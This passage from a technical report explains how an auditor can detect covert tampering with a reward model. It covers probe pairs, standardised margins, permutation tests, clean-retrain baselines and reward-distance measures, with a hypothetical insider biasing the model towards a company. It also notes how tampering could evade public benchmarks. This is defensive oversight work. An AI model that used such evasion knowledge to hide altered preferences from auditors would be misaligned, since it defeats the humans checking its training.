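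This method could help an investigator understand a difference, but it is poor at detecting one. It shows what information h contains, but the final layer may ignore that information or use it in the wrong direction. An insider who edited only w could change every score without changing h, so the reward model's MRMBench results would stay the same. The method also requires access to the weights.

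In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) study preferences that differ from person to person. They gave a language model a user's question, some of the user's history and a list of what that user wanted from an answer. The model wrote one answer that met these wishes and another that deliberately avoided them. This produced 2,830 pairs about arts, lifestyle and society. Gemini-3-Flash, acting as a judge, reached the highest accuracy in any of the three areas, 75.94%.

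The two answers in each pair are meant to differ only in how well they suit the user, and human raters mostly confirmed this. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the preferred answers at least 4.84 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones at most 1.49. But they also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness, at 4.30 to 4.55 compared with at least 4.89 for the preferred ones. Most reward models in the main test did clearly better than chance even though they received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal wishes and general ideas of a good answer, and the difference in helpfulness probably contributed too. An auditor who asks a language model to write two answers that differ only in their treatment of Halden could also get answers that differ in helpfulness.

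### Whether a model is good and whether it has changed

All of these suites compare a reward model with the right answer. A probe audit compares it with the declared baseline, which can give quite different results. Two reward models that each get 900 of 1,000 pairs right have the same 90% accuracy, but they may fail on the same 100 pairs and never disagree, or fail on entirely different pairs and disagree on 200.

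A targeted change is even harder to see in an average. If RewardBench happened to include five pairs about Halden and all five flipped from right to wrong, the share of wins would fall by 0.17 percentage points, too little to attract attention.

So a probe pair doesn't need a right answer. The auditor can include questions on which reasonable people disagree and keep pairs that the baseline gets wrong. If the current model gets right a pair that the baseline got wrong, it may well have improved, but it has still changed, and the update log should include the reason.

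The suites are also an uncertain guide to quality. Frick, Li and colleagues tested whether reward models with high benchmark scores produce better policies in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They used each of nine popular reward models from near the top of RewardBench to train a copy of the same Llama model. For each of 8,000 prompts, they drew 16 answers from the Llama model, paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the others, and trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy without a reinforcement learning loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

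Among these nine, a higher RewardBench score tended to go with a worse policy. Four of the trained policies ranked slightly below the original Llama model, although the differences were within the margin of error. Frick and colleagues offered their own suite, Preference Proxy Evaluations, as a better guide. Accuracy on its 16,038 human votes correlated at about 0.77 with the policies' Chatbot Arena ratings. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the best of many measures using the same nine models. They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the policy's rating better than its average result did, presumably because training exploits any weak spot.

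Nine models with similar benchmark scores are too few to settle the question. Malik and colleagues later tested 17 reward models with a wider range of scores, using each to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of language-model tests. The average rose to about 60 with every reward model that scored between about 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2, came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. One reward model from a different family scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the average only to 54.5. Scores on the old RewardBench and on Frick and colleagues' suite followed much the same pattern.

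Benchmark scores did much better at predicting best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers. Researchers also claim a closer link with training for newer suites. Huo and colleagues report a strong correlation between MRMBench and PPO results, and Ma and colleagues report that their suite predicts results better than earlier personalised ones. These studies suggest that a benchmark score can separate bad reward models from decent ones, but that the choice among decent ones depends heavily on the policy and the training method.

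### What a public suite can do for an auditor

A public suite is still worth running first, because it can reveal setup errors before the auditor uses up any secret probes. If the developer has declared a RewardBench 2 score of 76 and the auditor gets 41, she has probably used the wrong template or loaded the wrong file. Malik and colleagues needed only about 8 minutes to run the test on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes on one with 70 billion.

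A public suite can also catch crude tampering. As a control, Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on data with reversed preferences. The worst scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25% and a comparable reward model trained on intact labels scored about 60%. Training a policy with the worst model lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Only a very careless insider would leave such a trace, and narrower tampering like that in *Best-of-Venom* would probably go undetected.

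A public suite also can't be kept secret. An insider can download its pairs, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and tamper with preferences the suite doesn't test. Developers may already tune their models to the public tests without bad intent. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench suites agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which they took as a possible sign that developers had tuned to the first suite. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs could also leak into training data, and suggest periodically replacing the human votes with new ones.

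Running several public suites adds less than one might expect. For the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used in training, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97. The suites also concentrate on code, mathematics, refusals and general helpfulness, where an insider who wants to favour a company or a politician has little reason to alter preferences.

### Three kinds of purpose-written pair

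The secret set therefore needs new pairs. It should include some with large margins, some with small margins and some that isolate a name. The table gives an invented example of each. The altered model in the last column favours Halden.

| Kind | Prompt | Answer a | Answer b | Baseline margin | Altered model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor pair | A triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. What kind is it? | Acute, because every angle is below 90°. | Obtuse, because 80° is the largest angle. | +6.0 | +5.9 |
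| Near-tie | Halden's system failed last month. What should we request before we decide on renewal? | A written account of what went wrong. | A presentation of the improvements since then. | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Matched pair | Halden, Marlow and Orrin have made equal bids. Whom should we call first? | Call Halden first, then the other two. | Call Marlow first, then the other two. | +0.1 | +0.9 |

An anchor pair has one clearly better answer, which any competent reward model should prefer by a wide margin. The triangle question comes from RewardBench 2, but an auditor would write her own. Anchor pairs test whether the scoring works. If many of them flip, the likely cause is a wrong template, swapped answers or serious damage to the model, and the auditor needs to find it before interpreting the other probes. Anchor pairs also reveal changes of scale. If every anchor margin has grown by half, the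 developer may just have rescaled the scores, and the auditor should allow for that before interpreting the other margins.

Anchor pairs rarely flip, so they are bad at catching subtle tampering. Lowering a margin from 6.0 to 5.0 reduces the predicted chance that a labeller picks the better answer only from 99.8% to 99.3%. An equal drop from 0.1 to −0.9 reverses the preference and reduces that chance from 52% to 29%.

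Because of this sensitivity, the auditor writes near-ties, in which both answers are about equally good. In the example, a sensible adviser might suggest either request, but the second gives Halden a chance to make its case. A slight preference for the company is enough to change which answer scores higher. The auditor drafts two reasonable answers, scores them with the baseline and adjusts the wording until the margin is small. For a probe family, the baseline margin should still be somewhat larger than the ordinary variation between clean retrains.

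Near-ties matter most when the auditor can see only which answer wins. If she can see the scores, a drop of 1.0 in an answer's score is just as visible on an anchor pair. Near-ties are still useful in that case, because they resemble the choices where a biased reward model is most likely to change what the policy learns to write.

A matched pair has two answers that are identical except for one name, which can be the name of a person, party, company or country. The margin directly measures the preference for one name over the other. The earlier hospital example used a variant that copied the whole probe pair and replaced Halden's name with Marlow's. The variant is better for testing how the model treats a company, for example whether it excuses an outage, while a pair with two names is better for testing whom it recommends.

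The matched pair in the table did not flip because the baseline already leaned slightly towards Halden, and strengthening that preference did not change which answer ranked first. An auditor who counts flips needs some pairs in which the baseline leans the other way. If scores are available, she should also compare the margins.

She also needs more than two names. The rise from +0.1 to +0.9 could mean that someone has promoted Halden or marked down Marlow. Comparing each with the third bidder, Orrin, shows which. If the margin of Halden over Orrin has gone from 0.0 to +0.8, while that of Marlow over Orrin is still −0.1, then only Halden's position has changed.

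Swapping names is hard because the answer has to stay equally true. Praise for a country's free press may be accurate for Norway and false for Eritrea, and a reward model should score those two versions differently. Putting all the relevant facts in the prompt is safer. For example, a prompt could describe a plan to cut bus fares and attribute it to one party or another, with the same costs and number of passengers. The answers would then assess the plan in the same words. The margin may still not be exactly zero, since a reward model may score a famous name differently from an obscure one even if nobody has altered its preferences, so the auditor compares the margin with the baseline's.

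The number of pairs each family needs depends on how narrow a change the auditor hopes to catch. She should vary the situation as well as the wording. Twenty versions of the question about bids would measure one preference precisely, but they would miss an insider who had taught the model to play down Halden's outages without changing its recommendations.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Purpose-written pairs can only test names that somebody has thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, largely avoided this limit by scoring every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten openly available reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The answers included word fragments, emoji and scraps of code, and there were about 256,000 for models built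 on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

The rankings differed a lot, even between two models from the same developer. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other ranked "freedom" first, followed by words such as "opportunity", and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with these models, so an auditor who finds a reward model biased against some group can't conclude that an insider was responsible.

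An auditor could compare the baseline with the current model by asking a few questions such as "Which company, in one word, deserves a hospital's trust?", scoring every token in the vocabulary as an answer with both models, and listing the tokens that moved furthest up or down. The list might include a company that nobody had suspected. Christian and colleagues compared different reward models with each other and did not test a tampered one, so how well this would work is unknown.

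They repeated the test with "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and the second ranking was not simply the reverse of the first. Some tokens, such as "depends", scored high on both. Most of the models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when asked about the best thing, but five of the ten did the opposite when asked about the worst. An implanted dislike of a rival might therefore show up more clearly in a negative question, so it makes sense to ask both positive and negative questions.

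The models also tended to score common words higher, and their rankings differed partly because developers had built on different language models. A developer who moves to a new base model should therefore expect thousands of tokens to shift in rank even without tampering.

Single-token scoring has large gaps. Many names take several tokens, and an obscure one like "Halden" probably does. Scoring every two-token answer with a vocabulary of 128,000 would mean about 16 billion scores per question. Christian and colleagues looked at longer answers using an optimisation method that searches for extreme scores, which doesn't cover every possible answer. Another gap is that their main tests were in English.

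More fundamentally, a one-word answer looks nothing like the answers a reward model scores in training. A model that favors long replies excusing Halden's outages may not give the name alone an unusually high score. And if the preference depends on a trigger, it stays hidden unless the prompt contains the trigger. Scoring the vocabulary could suggest names for new probe families, but it can't replace those families.

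### Drawing pairs from several sources

Different test data can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reward model. ArmoRM, which led RewardBench in 2024, produces 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. In principle, the labels make the model easier to audit because an auditor could check each score on its own. An unreviewed online analysis tested whether each score could predict which answer people had preferred.

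Only one of the 19 scores passed on 800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, while 17 passed on RewardBench. The analysis also used pairs built from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated answers separately for five qualities. Each of these pairs differed clearly in one quality and little in the other four. The verbosity score was right on 39% of Anthropic's pairs and on 95% of the HelpSteer2 pairs that differed in verbosity. For helpfulness, the figures were 43% and 67%.

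The two sets of pairs tested verbosity differently, which helps explain the contrast in results. Anthropic's pairs tested whether people preferred the wordier answer, which they often don't, while the HelpSteer2 pairs tested whether the score could identify the wordier answer. The result for helpfulness is harder to explain, because in many of Anthropic's pairs people had chosen the answer for its helpfulness. As the analysis argues, those answers may have differed in too many ways to test a single score. The helpfulness score's worse-than-chance result could also come from a mistake in preparing the inputs, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

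Under either explanation, relying on one kind of probe pair can mislead an auditor. An auditor who had used only Anthropic's pairs would have rejected nearly all of ArmoRM's labels, and one who had used only RewardBench would have trusted nearly all of them. Similarly, if every probe about Halden were a question from a hospital manager, the auditor might conclude that the model is unbiased even though it favours Halden in news summaries, or report a general bias that exists only in advice on contracts.

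The answers also need to come from varied sources. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that each reward model tended to favour answers from the model it was built on or a closely related one. If one language model wrote all the answers that favour Halden and a person wrote all the others, a harmless switch to a new base model could move the entire family in one direction, as tampering would. Taking both answers in a pair from the same writer, and using several writers across the family, removes most of this risk. But using several people exposes the probes to more of them, so a small team might instead use several language models on its own machines.

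## Scoring the probes and testing for a difference

The auditor can now score every probe pair with both the baseline and the current model. Before comparing the results, she has to remove differences that don't affect preferences. Then she has to test whether the remaining differences are larger than those between two untampered training runs.

### From raw scores to standardised margins

Raw scores from two training runs aren't comparable, because training leaves a constant undetermined, and that constant can be different for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study of how to combine several reward models, write this as

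r′(x,a) = r(x,a) + C(x)

where C(x) depends on the prompt x but not on the answer. The new model's margin is then

r′(x,a) − r′(x,b) = [r(x,a) + C(x)] − [r(x,b) + C(x)] = r(x,a) − r(x,b)

C(x) cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so the two models make the same prediction about every labeller's choice. Preference data therefore can't determine C(x), and its values differ between training runs. One retrain might score every answer to the hospital manager's question 2.5 points higher than the baseline does, and every answer to a question about recipes 1 point lower. No single correction applied to every score would make the two models' scores match, but the margins between answers to the same question are the same in both.

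There are two exceptions. Eisenstein and colleagues fix C(x) by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. They also note that the problem doesn't arise for reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as whether a summary is accurate. An auditor who uses margins doesn't need to know which kind of model she has.

Identically trained reward models differ a great deal in their raw scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten such models and used each to score the RewardBench pairs on a scale from 1 to 20. They report the variance across the ten models. The table converts the median variances into standard deviations, which are in the same units as the scores.

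| RewardBench category | Typical spread in the better answer's score | Typical spread in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.95 | 1.17 |
| Chat Hard | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| Safety | 2.27 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning | 2.11 | 0.10 |

In every category, the margin between the two answers in a pair varied less across the ten models than either answer's score did. It would have varied more if the models had erred independently on the two answers, so most of the disagreement about scores, and nearly all of it on Reasoning, came from offsets that both answers shared. The remaining variation in the margins depends heavily on the subject, so a shift of 0.5 that would be ordinary on a chat probe would be remarkable on a mathematics probe.

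These figures may understate the variation between full retrains. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a very similar experiment in which the ten models shared the same foundation, which limits how much they can differ.

Margins also differ in scale. Two training runs can rank every pair identically while one produces margins 50% larger than the other's. Unlike C(x), scale affects the training penalty, but it also depends on choices unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as how long to train. Once a model ranks a pair correctly, widening the margin reduces the penalty further, so longer training tends to widen margins. Developers vary the length of training. For example, eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had gone through the data twice instead of the usual once.

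The anchor pairs, which have one clearly better answer, provide a common scale. The auditor takes the median size of a model's margins on these pairs and divides all its other margins by that number:

standardised margin = margin ÷ median anchor margin

Suppose the median anchor margin is 6.0 for the baseline and 9.0 for the current model. On one pair about Halden, the raw margin has risen slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3, but the standardised margin has fallen from 1.2/6.0 = 0.20 to 1.3/9.0 = 0.14. This preference hardly changed while the model's other preferences grew stronger. If the rest of the Halden family shows the same pattern, the auditor should investigate why.

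She should still report the change of scale, because it can affect the policy. In the earlier idealised example, with the penalty's weight β at 0.5 and even starting odds, stretching the margin from 1.2 to 1.8 would raise the odds from 11:1 to about 37:1. A developer can cancel the effect by raising β in proportion, and the update log should show whether anyone did. An insider who knew which probes were anchors could also inflate the anchors' margins to make everything else look smaller. Comparing the anchors' change of scale with the change across all the other families would probably expose this.

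Flips need no standardising, since neither a prompt's constant nor a change of scale can alter the sign of a margin.

### What to compute

For each pair, let d be the current model's standardised margin minus the baseline's. The auditor computes three statistics from the results.

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose preferred answer has changed. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the same measure for classifiers and calls it churn. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, but this limit is rarely useful because it is so high for any model that makes a fair number of mistakes.

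The mean shift of a family is the average of d over its pairs. It picks up movements too small to flip anything, but only if all the pairs point the same way. In the hospital manager's pair, answer a recommends getting competing bids, so a bias towards Halden lowers the margin, by 1.8 in the earlier example. In the pair about whom to call first, answer a names Halden, so the same bias raises the margin, by 0.8. A plain average of −1.8 and +0.8 is −0.5, and in a larger family such shifts could cancel completely. The auditor therefore reverses the sign wherever necessary to make a positive shift always mean a gain for Halden. The average is then +1.3. (These are raw margins, to keep the numbers familiar.)

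The largest family shift is the family mean with the largest absolute value. It matters most for a targeted change, which may move only one family.

### A permutation test for paired differences

Suppose five pairs in the Halden family have shifted by +0.9, +0.6, +0.7, −0.1 and +0.4, for a total of +2.5. If there were no systematic effect, each shift would have been as likely to be negative as positive. Of the 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these five numbers, only two give a total of 2.5 or more (the actual one and the one with all five positive). The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no systematic effect, is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06.

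With 40 pairs there are about a trillion assignments, so a computer tries a random selection. If it tries B of them and c match or exceed the real result, the p-value is

p = (c + 1)/(B + 1)

The added ones count the real result among the possibilities, which prevents the test from ever reporting a probability of zero.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, used this method to test whether reward models' confidence in the right answer falls after a change that shouldn't matter. They tested 26 models with ten kinds of change. Five altered the prompt, for instance by adding typos, a random username or a meaningless web link. The other five altered the answers by replacing words with synonyms, making the answers longer, reformatting them, translating them, or both translating and reformatting them.

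For each pair, Zang and colleagues computed the model's confidence in the better answer, σ(margin), before and after the change, and applied the sign-flipping test to the differences. They also computed an effect size, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. They counted a model as unsuitable only if the p-value was low and the effect size exceeded a tolerance chosen by the user. The effect size condition is useful because, with enough pairs, a trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value.

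Zang and colleagues report that, on ordinary chat prompts, 21 of the 26 models failed to stay reliable under both kinds of change. Altering the answers did more damage than altering the prompts, and synonyms and translation did the most, with translation having an effect as large as 0.74. The models stayed reliable on mathematics and code but not on chat and safety. The team then used each of ten reward models to train two policies, one with ordinary data and one with altered prompts and answers. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often the policy trained with altered data lost to the other in comparisons judged by GPT-5 (rank correlation −0.88). Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that shifts in confidence carry over into trained behaviour.

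The study measured how one model responded to changes in the text, whereas a probe audit compares models on the same text. The arithmetic is the same, with two adjustments. First, Zang and colleagues looked only for a fall in confidence, but an insider may strengthen or weaken a preference, so the auditor has to test in both directions. Second, she should use standardised margins, because confidence depends on the model's scale and barely changes when a large margin does.

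When two models are compared, a sign-flipping test can establish that they differ on a family, but not that the difference is unusual for an honest retrain. The test assumes that if nobody has interfered, a positive and a negative shift are equally likely on every pair, which is false for honest retrains. Suppose a clean retrain happens to lean towards Halden by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the 40 pairs. The test statistic is 0.05/(0.1/√40) = 3.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. The shift is real, and new probes about Halden would show it too, but it came only from a different random order of the training data.

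### Clean retrains as the noise level

The auditor needs to know how much two models differ when nobody has tampered with either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a language model to reason in such a language and repeated the same training with different seeds. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone implied an uncertainty of 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

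*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) first trained a detector once on each of several dataset sizes. Performance seemed to improve with size, and one of the steps between sizes was statistically significant under a test that accounted only for the choice of test items. The improvement disappeared when the detector was retrained at every size with three new seeds. Runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. The prediction changed with the seed for 6.2% of items, a higher figure presumably because it counts items that changed in any of the runs.

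Neither study used reward models, but Eisenstein and colleagues did. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds. They then used further seeds to turn each into five reward models per task, making 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models built on different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful replies in a conversation. A choice among 16 answers changes more easily than a choice between two, so this isn't a flip rate for probe pairs, but it shows that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree often.

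Eisenstein and colleagues also had pairs of reward models rank answers that a policy wrote at successive stages of training. The rankings agreed less as training went on, particularly when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak. Noise measured on a public benchmark may therefore be too low for probes whose answers come from a recent policy, so the auditor should measure it by scoring her own probes with the clean retrains.

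Noise also varies from pair to pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data in different random orders and computed the standard deviation of each pair's margin across the models. The models disagreed widely on a minority of pairs. If such pairs are concentrated in one family, that family will repeatedly look suspicious even when the model is retrained without tampering.

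A clean retrain must repeat every random step that went into making the current model, and no others. If the developer produced the current model by training the baseline a little further on new data, the auditor starts her retrains from the baseline too. Retrains from an earlier stage would vary more, and she might dismiss a real change as noise. If the developer has moved to a new base model, the retrains must use it too. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining disagree much more than those with the same pretraining, so retrains on the old base would make an honest update look like tampering.

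### A worked example with 2,000 pairs

Suppose the probe set has 2,000 pairs in 50 families of 40, and clean retrains flip 6% of the pairs on average. A clean model would then flip about 120 pairs, or an average of 2.4 per family.

An insider has made the current model favour Halden, and 12 of the 40 pairs in that family flip. The other 49 families behave normally and add about 118 flips, for a total of about 130. If flips are independent, the total for an honest model has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 10.6, so an honest model would reach 130 or more nearly one time in five. An auditor who looked only at the overall flip rate would see a rise from 6% to 6.5% and could not distinguish it from chance.

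The Halden family on its own looks very different. If each pair flips independently with probability 0.06, the number of flips in a family follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of 12 or more out of 40 is

Σ (from k = 12 to 40) C(40,k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(40−k) ≈ 0.0000025

or about 2.5 in a million. Here C(40,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 40.

But the auditor didn't know in advance which of the 50 families to look at, so she had 50 chances to find something odd. The simplest way to account for this is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The result is 0.000125, or about 1 in 8,000, which still looks like overwhelming evidence.

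It isn't, because the calculation treats the 40 pairs as 40 separate pieces of evidence, but they share a company, a subject and probably some phrasing. If a clean retrain leans slightly towards Halden, many near-ties in the family flip together. One way to allow for this is to use a beta-binomial distribution, which lets each family have its own flip rate in each retrain, averaging 6% but sometimes much higher. The table shows how the answer changes with the correlation between two flips in the same family.

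| Correlation between flips in a family | Chance of 12 or more flips in a given family | Average number of honest families, out of 50, with 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5 in a million | 0.0001 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 37 | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.02 would be hard to notice, yet it makes the result about 400 times as likely. At 0.1, an unaltered model would usually have at least one family with 12 flips, so the auditor would face a false alarm after most updates. She can therefore put little weight on the probability of 1 in 8,000 until she knows the correlation, which she can measure only with clean retrains.

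Writing more probes doesn't solve this. Another 400 pairs about Halden would measure the current model's leaning very precisely, but they wouldn't show how far honest models lean.

### Ranking the current model among clean retrains

The auditor can avoid the assumption of independence by treating each retrain as a single observation. She trains R clean retrains, compares each with the baseline, and records the largest number of flips in any one family. She does the same for the current model. If the current model is honest, it is just one more product of the same recipe, and each of the R + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest count. The p-value is

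p = (1 + number of retrains with a count at least as high)/(R + 1)

Suppose she has 19 retrains whose highest family counts range from 5 to 9, and the current model's is 12. The current model ranks first of 20, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. The p-value would be the same if all 40 Halden pairs had flipped. With R retrains, it can't fall below 1/(R + 1), because an unaltered model would rank first that often by chance. The minimum is 0.1 with nine retrains and 0.01 with 99. Matching the 1 in 8,000 from the binomial calculation would take 7,999 retrains.

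Using the highest count over all 50 families already corrects for testing that many, because every retrain also had 50 chances to produce an odd family. If the auditor instead ranked the models separately on each family and applied the Bonferroni correction, she would need a p-value of 0.001 in a single family to reach 0.05 overall, which requires at least 999 retrains.

The same method works with mean shifts, but the auditor first has to divide each family's shift by the family's usual spread across retrains. A shift of 0.40 in a family where retrains typically vary by 0.20 becomes 2, while a shift of 0.25 where they vary by 0.05 becomes 5, so the second shift is more surprising. To keep the ranking fair, the auditor has to compute the spread from all R + 1 models, including the one under suspicion.

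Few auditors will get even 19 retrains of a large reward model. With fewer, they can get a smaller p-value than ranking allows only by assuming a distribution for the noise. If a family's mean shifts follow a normal distribution across retrains, nine retrains are enough for a t-test. A shift five standard deviations from the retrains' average then gives a p-value of about 0.0015, while ranking can go no lower than 0.1. But correcting for 50 families raises the t-test's p-value to about 0.07, and nine retrains are far too few to check whether rare, large shifts follow a normal distribution.

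An auditor can reduce the correction by recording a short list of families of special concern before scoring anything. If Halden were one of three families on that list, the corrected p-value would be about 0.004. If she chose the three after seeing the results, she would still have to correct for all the families tested.

She can also use a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, when deciding what to investigate. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no greater than α × k/L, where L is the number of tests and α is the tolerated share of false alarms. It flags that result and all the smaller ones. With 50 families and α = 0.05, the limits are 0.001 for the first, 0.002 for the second and 0.003 for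 the third. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0015, 0.0018 and 0.0025, the third is within its limit, so the procedure flags all three families, whereas the Bonferroni correction would flag none. Zang and colleagues adapted the procedure so that it also adjusts the limits for groups of tests in which real effects seem more common.

That trade-off is reasonable when the next step is only a closer look at the data. The stricter correction is more appropriate when the next step is accusing a member of staff, and a rank of first among 20 is weak evidence on its own.

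### Measuring the distance between two reward models

Some researchers have tried to summarise the difference between two reward functions in a single number and to prove what that number implies for the policies trained on them. If this worked for reward models, an auditor could skip the families and check whether the number was small.

The best-known proposal is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020). They worked with multi-step tasks, such as steering through a maze, in which an agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward R(s,a,s′). Adding certain bonuses to this reward, known as potential shaping, doesn't change which policy is best. For example, the agent might gain reward for moving towards a place and lose the same amount for moving away. Potential shaping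 plays roughly the role that C(x) plays for a reward model.

EPIC first replaces each reward function with a standard version that has the shaping removed:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. E stands for an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen sample of steps, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. The distance is

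D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for reward functions that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

A reward model that scores one answer to one prompt is a much simpler case. There are no later steps, so γ is 0, and the formula just subtracts the prompt's average score from each answer's score. With two answers per prompt, this leaves half the margin for one and minus half for the other. The correlation is then

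ρ = Σ m₀m₁ / √(Σ m₀² × Σ m₁²)

where m₀ and m₁ are the two models' margins and the sums run over all the probe pairs. EPIC therefore does much the same as standardised margins, but it combines all the pairs into one number.

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the harm that a small distance can hide. Regret is the reward lost, by the standard of the first reward function, when someone uses the best policy for the second function instead of the best policy for the first. They showed that

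regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the first function's rewards. K describes the coverage. It has to be large enough that K times the sample's share of any kind of step is at least the share that the two best policies give it. If 1 in 100 of a policy's answers concern Halden but only 1 in 10,000 of the scored answers do, K is at least 100. If none do, no value of K is large enough and the theorem gives no limit.

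A small distance rules out very little, as the 2,000-pair example shows. Suppose the 1,960 pairs outside the Halden family keep the same margins, with a typical size of 2, while all 40 Halden margins go from +1.2 to −0.6. Then ρ is 0.992 and D is 0.064. A clean retrain that kept every preference but added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each margin would have a distance of about 0.12. By this measure, a model that reversed its preference on every Halden probe is closer to the baseline than the clean retrain. The theorem still holds in this case, but even with K at 1, its limit on the regret is slightly more than ‖R‖₂, which excludes hardly anything.

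Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show how poor coverage can hide a difference between reward functions. In their maze task, Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than it did for reaching the real goal. When the sample of steps came from an expert who went straight to the goal, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, no larger than the measurement error. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, while those trained on the true reward scored −5.2. With a sample that mixed expert and random movements, the distance rose to 0.397. They recommend covering a broad range of plausible situations. Similarly, a probe set can miss an altered preference in a reward model if no probe family covers it.

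Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, raised a more basic objection to EPIC, although Gleave was one of them. They call a distance sound if it limits regret as a share of everything that was at stake. Formally, there has to be a constant U such that, whenever the second reward function rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × D

Here J₁(π) is a policy's expected total reward under the first function, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies. They proved that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which measures regret relative to ‖R‖₂, because ‖R‖₂ can be very large even when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny.

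In an invented game, for example, the player presses one of two buttons at each step, and then a coin toss adds or subtracts 100 points. The first reward function adds a point for the left button and subtracts one for the right, and the second does the reverse. The coin accounts for nearly all the variation in both, so their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01. Yet the player can choose only the button, and the two functions rank the buttons in opposite order.

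Skalse and colleagues' family of distances, STARC, also removes differences of this kind, which don't affect how policies compare. They proved that every STARC distance is sound, and that when the distance is large, the two reward functions disagree substantially about some pair of policies. EPIC has neither property, and can give a nonzero distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

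The coin toss has no exact counterpart when a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, because nothing random happens after the answer. It could matter for reward models that score an AI agent's work over many steps. Averaging can hide the Halden problem in both settings, and STARC doesn't fix this, since its guarantee also compares the loss with everything at stake over the whole task. A policy can give terrible advice about one supplier and still have very low regret if its answers on every other subject are excellent.

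The distance is also hard to estimate. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with an equivalent version of itself and estimated the distance at 0.90, although the true distance was 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite function was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the functions in the right order. An auditor who used such an estimate would need clean retrains to interpret it, as she does for flips.

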